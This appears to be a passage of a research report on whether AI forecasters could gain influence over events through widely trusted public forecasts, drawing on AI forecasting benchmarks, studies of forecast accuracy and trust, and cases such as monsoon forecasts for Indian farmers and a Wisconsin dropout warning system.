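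One proposed safeguard, discussed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), is a "counterfactual" oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Heitzig objects that once someone reads the answer, it no longer describes the world they are in. Rubi and Johannes point out that if two companies each run such an oracle, each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but takes account of the other's, and the two settle only when they reach a self-consistent forecast. The safeguard therefore does little if people can see a similar forecast from another oracle.

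### Cases of interference

*Real-Life Examples* looks for real cases of the problems the parable describes. In one case, an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, by 30% to 26%. Nobody knew whether the poll was real. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the result and soon after said he would take a "hard look" at running.

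A forecast with no record of accuracy can therefore move a market, but traders reversed almost half of the fall within a day. The poll may have mattered more to Kid Rock, who alone could decide whether to run.

The 2014 Ebola epidemic may be an example of a forecast having a much larger effect. A forecast published that summer projected that there might be 1.4 million cases by early 2015. The true number was far lower, and later accounts described the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped bring about the international response. If those accounts are right, a single forecast helped prevent a disaster by persuading governments and aid agencies to act. The forecast assumed no further intervention, though, so the lower number does not mean the forecasters misjudged how people would react.

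A reader of the collection suggested the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. The reader said that option prices varied widely before the model was published, then converged on its figures because traders became willing to deal at those prices. This case is the closest to what proponents expect, since many traders relied on the same formula and could expect others to as well. But traders could also profit by correcting prices that strayed from the formula, so trust in it was not the only cause of the convergence.

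These cases are weak evidence about how often forecasts change events. The collection describes some of them as speculative and includes only cases where interference seemed to have occurred. In some, the influence did not come from a forecast. States introduced permanent surnames partly to make people easier to tax and conscript, which made the population more predictable, but they did so through government power and not by publishing forecasts. On ReplicationMarkets, where participants predict whether scientific findings will hold up, a coordinated group manipulated the forecasts by producing about a third of the survey responses in one round.

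### Accuracy, reach and deference

Most of the thought experiments start from an oracle that people already trust. Proponents can point to greater accuracy, wider reach and more deference to explain why an AI forecaster would gain that trust and why its influence would then grow so much. This section assembles the argument from the parable, the writing on oracles and readers' replies to both.

The more accurate a forecast is, the more people lose by ignoring it. Suppose a lender can judge correctly 70% of the time whether a company will survive the year, and a forecaster who is right 75% of the time disagrees with her. If survival and failure were equally likely beforehand and the two make mistakes independently, the forecaster is right in 56% of such disagreements, so the lender loses little by trusting herself. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time, that share rises to about 98%, and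 she loses a lot by ignoring the forecast.

One reader of *Real-Life Examples* summed up the next step as "Predictive accuracy brings trust, and trust brings power." Another recalled a legendary scam in which a swindler wins trust without being able to predict anything. The swindler tells half of a mailing list that a stock will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. With 1,024 names, one person will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten rounds. A public forecaster would find this trick harder, because people could compare the predictions they received.

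With wider reach, everyone would see the same forecast and know that others had seen it. The forecast can then influence even people who think it is wrong. In Heitzig's example, an investor who doubts a forecast of 10% may still hold back her money, because she expects other investors to believe it and a start-up without funding is likely to fail. Wider reach can therefore change outcome sensitivity too, as with the depositors and drivers described earlier.

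Deference would remove the independent judgement that now limits the influence of forecasts. A voter today weighs each poll against other polls and her own impression of the race, so she adjusts her estimate only part of the way towards any one figure. If she stopped forming her own estimate, she would have nothing to weigh against the forecast. Deference would also remove a check on errors. A lender who reads a company's accounts may notice that they do not fit a forecast of failure. If he follows the forecast without checking, he will cut off the loan and may cause the failure.

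Reach and weight multiply because a forecast changes a decision only if the person making it both receives the forecast and believes it. In case B, the bank described earlier, reach is 0.1, weight is 0.2 and outcome sensitivity is 3, which gives a slope of 0.06. Raising reach alone to 1 would give a slope of 0.6, and raising weight alone to 1 would give 0.3. Raising both to 1 would give 3, compared with 0.84 if the two separate gains were added. Raising each to only 0.6 would give 1.08.

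This supports the proponents' claim that several moderate changes could have a large combined effect, with two qualifications. First, the effects of accuracy and deference overlap, because both increase the weight people give a forecast. Someone who already fully believes a forecast because of its record cannot believe it more by deferring to it. Second, because the factors multiply, one small factor can keep the combined effect small, as low outcome sensitivity seems to have done in Gerber and colleagues' experiments on turnout.

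### Do past forecasters count as evidence?

Proponents can also object to sceptics using past forecasters to predict an AI forecaster's influence. Those forecasters were often wrong, rivals disputed their figures, and many people never consulted them. Measurements of their influence may therefore reveal little about a forecaster that almost everyone consults and believes. *Predicting perverse donors* similarly argues that anyone who intuitively expects events to turn out much the same with or without a forecast is assuming that the forecast does not change behaviour much.

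The objection fits the postcard experiments, because many people may never have read the cards. It fits Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment less well, because that experiment already reached every participant. It also fits Westwood and colleagues' survey experiment less well, because a weight of about a half is well above the bottom of the range. The objection is stronger for bank runs and similar outcomes, which the experiments did not cover.

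In this report's reconstruction of their case, sceptics can reply that if polls and teachers' expectations are too different from an AI forecaster to count as evidence, so are the Ebola forecast and the Black-Scholes model. Proponents would then have only thought experiments. With these they can show that a slope above 1 would give a forecaster a choice of outcomes, but not that any real slope will rise that high.

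Proponents can avoid this problem by claiming only that past cases are relevant but had low reach and low weight, and that both will rise. They then need separate evidence that people respond more to accurate forecasts, that a forecast influences people more when everyone has seen it, and that people will defer to an AI system. In case B, a forecaster that reached everyone would still need a weight above one-third to raise the slope above 1.

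## Whether a near-infallible forecaster of human affairs is possible

The proponents' case starts from accuracy. The lender in the example lost little by ignoring a forecaster who was right 75% of the time, but a lot by ignoring one who was right 99% of the time. AI systems now seem to forecast world events about as well as the best people. A forecaster could be right 99% of the time about questions that people find hard only if human affairs are predictable enough.

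### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events have proven unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models.

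Half of ForecastBench's questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these market questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's data did not rule out equal accuracy (the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind), but a modest gap in either direction could produce the same result. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to cover the two years since then with a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over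 time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* says that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems had no questions in common. He wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, and says that no leading AI laboratory has accepted the company's invitation to hold one. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute confirmed that the questions did not overlap. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 and does not appear to have published a result by early October.

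Forecasters on ForecastBench can also see the market's price when they answer a market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The test was slightly harsh because entrants saw a price ten days older, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved questions.

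The price helps a great deal. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. They would have scored about 71 by copying the price.

Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the summer cup. An AI system won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

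This was earlier than some forecasts of AI progress implied. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but that projection covered general models with a standard prompt rather than specialised systems.

Luck can matter a lot in a tournament of about fifty questions, and Preseen's system dropped out of the top five in the summer. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than rigorous head-to-head tests.

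AI systems are also weaker on some questions that matter for steering, such as conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters. A public forecaster has a harder version of this task, because it must work out what will happen if it publishes one figure rather than another.

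### The irreducible-error argument

Even if AI systems have caught up with people, they may not get much further. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They especially mean teams of people using simple automated tools, so an AI system that beats individual entrants in a tournament does not refute their prediction.

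Their reason is irreducible error, the forecasting error that remains however able the forecaster, because the event is partly random or unknowable. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a forecast *q* that does not affect the event, the expected score has two parts:

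expected squared error = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that someone would give after making perfect use of everything knowable at the time. If *p* is 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the avoidable error is 0.01 and the irreducible error is 0.21. Saying 70% would reduce the total error only from 0.22 to 0.21, and the less likely outcome would still occur in 30% of such cases.

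Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the irreducible error in geopolitical forecasting is large and that people are already close to it. If only the second claim is wrong, AI could forecast better than any human and still be far from infallible.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, which leaves an error of about 0.12. A calibrated forecaster who always said 86% or 14% would have the same error. If the irreducible error on those questions were 0.10, the best possible AI would do only as well as a calibrated forecaster who always said 89% or 11%. If it were 0.02, the AI would do as well as one who always said 98% or 2%, which is close to infallible.

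Nobody can observe the irreducible error directly. A forecaster's long-run score on a set of questions sets an upper limit on it, and a better forecaster lowers that limit. Evidence that people and AI systems have similar scores today therefore can't establish how much forecasts could still improve.

### Why simple models do almost as well as markets

One way to look for a limit to forecasting accuracy is to see whether more sophisticated methods keep improving forecasts. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

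Goel and colleagues built a football model that used only the home team's usual advantage and each team's results in its last 16 games. It missed the final points difference by about 13.7 points, while the Las Vegas betting market missed by 13.3, only 3% better. A prediction market for films' opening-weekend revenue was 6% better than a model based on the number of cinema screens and web searches. They concluded that two or three facts provided nearly all the predictive power, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

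Alexander replies that a small percentage can hide a large relative gain. A model that ignored which teams were playing missed by 14.5 points. Knowing the teams and how good they were therefore reduced the error by 0.8 points. Switching to the market's forecast reduced it by another 0.4, making the total improvement 50% larger. He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched.

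Goel and colleagues partly anticipated this. They checked games between a winning and a losing team, which made up 37% of the data, and the markets still had only a small advantage. They also chose films because nobody designs a film's revenue to be uncertain.

Geopolitical questions seem more predictable than sports questions. The best forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points on Metaculus, but by only about 0.04 in the football study. Some of that difference comes from easy questions, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

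The study is better evidence of diminishing returns than of a hard limit. Two methods can make similar errors because the remaining variation is random, or because both lack the same information. Still, the best methods were far from infallible. For films, the market's typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 1.9, so a film it expected to earn $10 million might well earn $5 million or $19 million.

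### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. To estimate how far, he uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then takes three past advances as "anchors" and asks what AI would score if it beat the best people by a similar margin.

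- In the prediction-market anchor, AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Goel and colleagues' study. That gives a score of 56.
- In the Samotsvety anchor, AI beats Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters. That gives 65.
- In the chess anchor, people are as far from perfect forecasting as top players are from perfect chess. The best chess programs can now give a top player a head start worth about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three, which is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals gives a score of about 85.

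To show what the scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market prices at 50%. On average, the three AI systems would give it probabilities of about 54%, 56% and 62%.

An AI with these averages could still make much bolder individual forecasts. Suppose that half of all events priced at 50% happen and that the AI is calibrated. It could average 62% by always saying either 74% or 26%, because some of the events it puts at 26% would happen. It could also average 62% by being certain about 24% of the questions and saying 50% on the rest. The table applies the same arithmetic to each anchor and to a forecaster who always says 95% or 5%.

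| | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | If equally confident every time | If certain on some questions and 50% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market anchor | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | Certain on 8% |
| Samotsvety anchor | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | Certain on 12% |
| Chess anchor | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | Certain on 24% |
| Near-infallible forecaster | not given | 90.5% | 95% or 5% | Certain on 81% |

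Even the most generous anchor is therefore far from near-infallible on questions that divide the market. But a forecaster with that average could still be nearly certain about a minority of them, and if it could tell which ones, it might have considerable influence in those cases.

Alexander concedes that several steps are weak. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which he calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. With a score of 50, Samotsvety leads the professionals by 15 points, and adding another 15 to its score gives the anchor of 65. With a score of 40, the lead shrinks to 5 points and the anchor falls to 45. The same change would cut the chess margin from 45 points to 15 and lower the chess anchor from 85 to 55 or less.

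The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps do not represent equal gains in accuracy, although Alexander says that most of the distortion is below zero. He worked out some of the figures roughly, with help from AI. The chess figure may be too low, since he can't tell whether chess programs have stopped improving.

Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can play itself millions of times. Alexander answers that he uses chess only to estimate how far top players fall short of the best possible play, not how easily AI could reach it. Chess also has no dice or hidden information, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. The gap between top players and perfect play shows that experts can be far from optimal, but it can't be used to estimate how much of politics is random.

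The other anchors don't measure irreducible error either. They show how much forecasting improved in the past, and AI could improve by less than that or by several times as much. Alexander expects the trend to provide better evidence within about two years. He estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 in July 2026, and the models have been gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would pass the professionals in about six months and reach 56 in late 2028. A plateau near 35 or 40 would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

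*Tetlock Among the Machines* gives one reason to expect some further progress. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply probability. Developers can probably fix problems like these, but that would reduce only the avoidable error.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

So far, this section has assumed that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. For public forecasts, which can, the 1954 theorem showed that a self-consistent forecast exists under certain conditions, but it didn't show how to find one. Perdomo proved in 2025 that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if it starts out knowing nothing about how people will react and their response can jump after a tiny change in the forecast.

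The algorithm learns from repeated rounds of forecasting. Before each forecast, it checks whether its past forecasts near each possible figure were too low or too high. If they were too low at every figure, it forecasts 100%, and if they were too high at every figure, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise, it looks for a figure at which the past errors balance. After many rounds, it can randomly pick one of the rules it used and apply it to a new case. The calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

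This avoids one of the difficulties Palacio-Vera raised about the 1954 result, because the forecaster no longer needs to know the response function. But it does need many similar cases. A hospital that forecasts readmissions has thousands, while a forecaster of wars between major powers has very few.

Calibration is also a low standard, as the town with its constant 30% chance of rain showed. Perdomo's proof contains an example in which the best-calibrated forecasts are the least informative. Suppose that an event's probability is always one point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No single forecast can then match the probability it produces. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast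 and 49% after the second, which averages 50%.

These forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. If the forecaster instead announced 0% every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Announcing 100% every time would do equally well. Both strategies would be slightly miscalibrated but almost always right.

In this example, the forecaster becomes nearly infallible by influencing the event, without knowing more about the world. The forecast changes how uncertain the event is, so irreducible error is no longer a fixed property of the event.

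That is possible only because the outcome follows the forecast almost point for point. Suppose instead that the event has a 50% chance without a forecast and the response slope is 0.14, the figure implied by Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policy opinions. Announcing 100% would raise the chance to only 57%, and the forecaster would be wrong 43% of the time. A forecaster can make an outcome nearly certain this way only if it already strongly influences that outcome, so proponents can't use this mechanism to explain where the influence comes from.

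### Which questions might allow near-certainty

The evidence is stronger for an AI that forecasts better than any human than for one that is near-infallible. AI may already outperform every human in some short-range tournaments, and would do so more widely if the trend continued moderately. None of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI will be near-infallible about human affairs in general, though it could be on particular kinds of question.

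Near-infallible forecasting looks most promising for questions whose answers are largely settled by information that already exists but is scattered or tedious to process. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system has read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A company's accounts, court filings and supplier records might likewise show, months before its lenders notice, that it is almost certain to fail. AI systems have an advantage on such questions because they can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week.

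Events are also easier to forecast over short horizons. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Greater skill can therefore extend the period over which an event is predictable, but perhaps not indefinitely. The article notes that weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and nobody knows whether politics has a comparable limit.

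Hatch expects AI to forecast very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, and regards geopolitics, policy and emerging technology as the hard cases. Near-certainty is least likely when many people have yet to decide, rivals are trying to surprise each other, or the result depends on a narrow margin, all of which are true of a close election.

Alexander suggests that some long-range questions might also have little irreducible error. A good enough forecaster who understood both AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet, and perhaps on how governments react to the forecast. And by Alexander's account, top human and AI forecasters have so far underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

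A near-certain forecast can steer events only if other people are still unsure of the outcome and able to change it. This requirement excludes many of the easiest questions. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and a forecaster who agreed with those prices would almost always be right but would tell people little. The requirement also excludes many events that are nearly settled, such as an election after most of the votes are in. The remaining cases include the failing company, whose lenders can still act on the forecast, and outcomes such as bank runs, where belief in the forecast can itself remove the uncertainty.

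## Whether people respond more when forecasts are more accurate

AI systems already forecast some world events about as well as the best people do, and may soon do better. Greater accuracy would give them more influence only if people respond more to better forecasts. For the proponents to be right, the response would also have to rise steeply enough with accuracy to turn the small effects measured so far into large ones.

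Weather forecasts are useful for testing whether people respond more to more accurate forecasts, because reacting to a forecast doesn't change the weather. Researchers can therefore measure a forecast's accuracy and people's response separately. This is harder with election forecasts, because voters who react to a forecast may change the result used to judge its accuracy.

### The weight a forecast deserves

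Suppose a farmer expects the monsoon to arrive on 20 June, and her estimates are typically off by 10 days. A forecaster then predicts 10 June. How far she should move her estimate toward that date depends on how the forecaster's typical error compares with hers.

Statisticians make this comparison using precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error (strictly, the standard deviation). If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the rational weight is:

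weight = forecast's precision / (forecast's precision + precision of her own estimate)

If the forecaster's typical error is 20 days, the forecast's precision is 1/400 and hers is 1/100. The weight is then 0.2, so she moves a fifth of the way towards 10 June and expects the monsoon on 18 June. The table shows how her beliefs change as the forecaster's error shrinks.

| Forecaster's typical error | Weight | Date she now expects | Chance she gives of rain by 20 June |
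|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 20 June | 50% |
| 20 days | 0.2 | 18 June | 59% |
| 10 days | 0.5 | 15 June | 76% |
| 5 days | 0.8 | 12 June | 96% |
| 2.5 days | 0.94 | 11 June | Over 99% |
| 1 day | 0.99 | 10 June | Over 99% |

Halving the error from 20 days to 10 multiplies the weight by 2.5. The next halving multiplies it by 1.6, and the one after that by less than 1.2. The weight approaches 1 but cannot pass it, because someone who fully believes a forecast can do no more than adopt it.

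The last column shows that the farmer also becomes less uncertain. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) models farmers who combine their own expectations with a forecast in this way, and finds the same effect. This can matter a great deal for an all-or-nothing decision. If the farmer will plant cotton only when she is at least 90% sure of rain by 20 June, she will not plant it after hearing from a forecaster with a 10-day error but will after hearing from one with a 5-day error, even though the weight she gives the forecast rises only from 0.5 to 0.8. Among thousands of farmers with different thresholds, such switches would add up to a smoother response, but a single powerful person might change course abruptly once a forecaster became accurate enough.

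The formula assumes that the farmer knows how accurate the forecaster is and has some information that the forecaster lacks. If the forecaster has already made good use of everything the farmer knows, she should adopt the forecast completely, even if its typical error is large, because her own estimate adds nothing.

### How much accuracy alone could add

The response slope is the product of reach, weight and outcome sensitivity. If greater accuracy raises only the weight, which can't exceed 1, the slope can grow by a factor of at most 1 divided by the current weight. In the survey experiment by Westwood and colleagues, people gave a win probability a weight of roughly 0.54, so full belief (a weight of 1) would not quite double its effect. If the current weight were 0.2, full belief would multiply the effect by five.

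Accuracy alone can therefore push a slope above 1 only if the slope is already larger than the weight people give the forecast. Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment found a slope of about 0.14. If participants had fully believed the poll, the slope would have exceeded 1 only if the weight they actually gave it was below 0.14. The experiment did not measure that weight, but a weight that low would mean participants had almost ignored the poll.

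A more accurate forecaster can also publish more extreme probabilities and remain calibrated. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance without a forecast, and its response slope is 0.135 when people give the forecast a weight of 0.5. Publishing 60% would raise the outcome's probability by 1.35 points. If people fully believed the forecast, the slope would double to 0.27, and publishing 99% would raise the probability by about 13 points, almost ten times as much.

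But the outcome would then have only a 63% chance of happening, so a forecaster that had to stay accurate could not publish 99%.

### Indian farmers and the monsoon

Around the end of June each year, the India Meteorological Department forecasts how far rainfall from July to September will differ from normal. Farmers have to decide how much to spend on seed, fertiliser and labour before they know whether the forecast is right. The forecast's accuracy varies widely across the country, and Rosenzweig and Udry used this variation in *Forecasting Profitability* (2014) to test whether farmers respond more to better forecasts. They measured accuracy, which meteorologists call skill, by the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall.

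They first studied six villages from 2005 to 2011. In the four villages in Maharashtra, the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall was about 0.27. In the two in Andhra Pradesh, it was not positive, so the forecast was useless there. Across all six villages, farmers spent 1.5% more on planting when the rainfall forecast was one percentage point higher. The estimated response in Andhra Pradesh was less than a third of that in Maharashtra and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

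In an earlier version of the paper, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) wrote that farmers respond "not at all when there is no skill". Two villages are too few to establish that, because a small response could easily go undetected. In a larger sample of 2,219 farmers across India, farmers also responded more where the forecast had more skill. Those with irrigation, who lose less in a dry year, were less sensitive to skill. Among farmers without irrigation in a place with a correlation of 0.43, a forecast one percentage point higher raised planting investment by an estimated 9%.

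This is the most direct evidence that influence rises with accuracy, but accuracy was not randomly assigned, so districts with better forecasts may differ in other ways that make farmers more responsive. Rosenzweig and Udry checked two likely differences, rice growing and the variability of rainfall, and neither explained the result. They estimated forecast skill from only about seven years of local rainfall data. When they corrected for the resulting error, the estimated effect of skill became larger.

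The study cannot show how people would respond to a near-infallible forecaster, because even the better monsoon forecasts were poor. If a forecast equals actual rainfall plus random error, and a farmer otherwise knows only how much rainfall usually varies, the rational weight on the forecast is the square of its correlation with actual rainfall. That weight is 0.07 in the Maharashtra villages and 0.18 where the correlation is 0.43. At such low weights, better accuracy could still multiply the response several times. There is less room for growth where people already give forecasts a weight of one half.

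Rosenzweig and Udry later found, in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, that migration and rural wages also respond to the forecast where it is accurate. A trusted forecast can therefore affect a whole local economy, including people who never hear it, even though it does not change the rainfall it predicts.

### When trust and accuracy come apart

People respond to how accurate they believe a forecaster is, which may differ from its real accuracy. Rosenzweig and Udry assume that farmers know how good their local forecast is, but don't settle how farmers would learn this.

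One of their own examples is a 2012 press report about Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on fertiliser and seed after the department stood by its forecast of a normal monsoon. At the time of the report, rainfall was 22% below normal. For India as a whole, when the department forecast above-normal or below-normal rain between 1999 and 2010, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Participants in Westwood and colleagues' voting game likewise responded to win probabilities that were random numbers. A forecaster can therefore have influence with almost no accuracy, at least until people have seen enough failures.

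In a trial by Burlig and colleagues, farmers' trust in a forecast lagged behind its accuracy. The trial tested a new forecast of the monsoon's arrival date in the Indian state of Telangana, made by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. On past data, the forecasting method was accurate to within a week in each of the ten years before the trial, and correct in 73% of the years from 1965 to 2015. Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance, and 100 to receive neither. A well-known crop research institute helped run the trial so that farmers would find the forecast credible.

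Farmers in the forecast villages had expectations 26% closer to the forecast date than farmers in the villages that received neither offer, which implies that they gave the forecast an average weight of about 0.26. Those who accepted the forecast may have given it more weight, because the average covers everyone who was offered it, whether or not they accepted it.

The forecast probably deserved more weight than 0.26. The monsoon's arrival date in Telangana typically varies by about 20 days from year to year. For a farmer who knew nothing else and assumed that the forecast had a typical error of 10 days, the rational weight would be 0.8. A weight of 0.26 makes sense only for someone who thinks the forecast's typical error is about 1.7 times as large as her own. Some farmers may have had good local information, but the farmers had also never used this forecast before and knew its record only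 from what they had been told.

Although farmers gave the forecast only modest weight, it had large effects on what they did. Those who learned that the monsoon would arrive earlier than they had expected, which signals a longer growing season, cultivated 21% more land than similar farmers in the comparison villages and spent 31% more on farming. Those who learned that it would arrive later than they had expected cultivated 22% less land. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast made no significant change.

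Burlig and colleagues gave everyone the same forecast, so their trial can't tell us whether farmers would have responded less to a less accurate one. But it does show that people can act strongly on a forecast they only partly believe. If greater trust raised the weight farmers put on the forecast from 0.26 to 1, their beliefs would move almost four times as far. Land use might not change in proportion, because farmers have limited land to plant.

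### Temperature forecasts and deaths

Weather forecasts in the United States have long been accurate enough that many people use them every day. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecast. They controlled for the actual temperature to estimate the effect of forecast errors on deaths.

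On days forecast to average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool led to about 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about 3% of the average daily death rate. Forecasts that were too hot had no detectable effect on deaths. Accurate forecasts may save lives by changing what people do. In surveys of how Americans spend their time, people spent about 40 fewer minutes on leisure when the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher, even if the actual temperature was the same.

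Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year. They assume that people would respond to a given forecast as they do now, so the lives are saved because people take precautions on the right days. Accuracy can therefore make a forecast much more useful without giving the forecaster more influence. For example, someone who stays indoors whenever the forecast is above 35°C benefits from a more accurate forecast, even though she responds to a given forecast the same way as before.

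Shrader and colleagues compared counties to see whether people rely more on better forecasts. Forecast errors caused fewer deaths in counties where forecasts were usually less accurate, which suggests that people there relied on forecasts less. The pattern appeared in all four temperature ranges they examined, but the estimates were noisy, and the counties differed in many other ways. Shrader and colleagues cite similar findings from China, where the usual accuracy of temperature forecasts affected how much people adjusted their working hours in response to them.

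If people do respond more to more accurate forecasts, an error of a given size does more harm when the forecaster is usually right, because more people have acted on it. Total harm then falls only if errors become rare faster than reliance on the forecaster grows. Shrader and colleagues expect that large improvements in accuracy could eventually change how people use forecasts, and say their estimate of lives saved may therefore be too low.

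### Elections in which voters already know the result

Voters in French elections have no reason to doubt the first-round results. Pons and Tricaud found that candidates who narrowly led the first round had a 5.8-point advantage, which is no larger than the 8.1-point shift in Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment, though the units differ. The comparison gives no sign that voters respond many times more strongly to information they can fully trust, but it is only a rough check because first-round results and polls differ in more than accuracy.

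Exit polls can even reveal the winner while some people are still voting. In some French territories, people have voted after exit polls had in effect revealed the national result. Such voters have strong reason to believe the forecast but almost no power to change the result. They might stay at home, or vote for the winner to be on the winning side. Either response could be large, but the response slope of the national result would still be close to zero.

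Election forecasts usually become more accurate as fewer people are left to vote, so to change a result, an AI forecaster would need to be accurate and trusted well before voting day.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A forecast can be accurate, reach the right people early enough for them to act, and still change little. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could see the scores online, with a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) assessed the system using data on about 215,000 pupils.

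The labels sorted pupils well. Almost 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The scores consistently underestimated the chance of graduation, so they were not calibrated. This matters less than it might seem, because schools mainly used the system to decide whom to help first.

A high-risk label is meant to be self-negating, because a school that sees it should give the pupil extra help, which should make graduation more likely. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for the label. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off was probably due to it.

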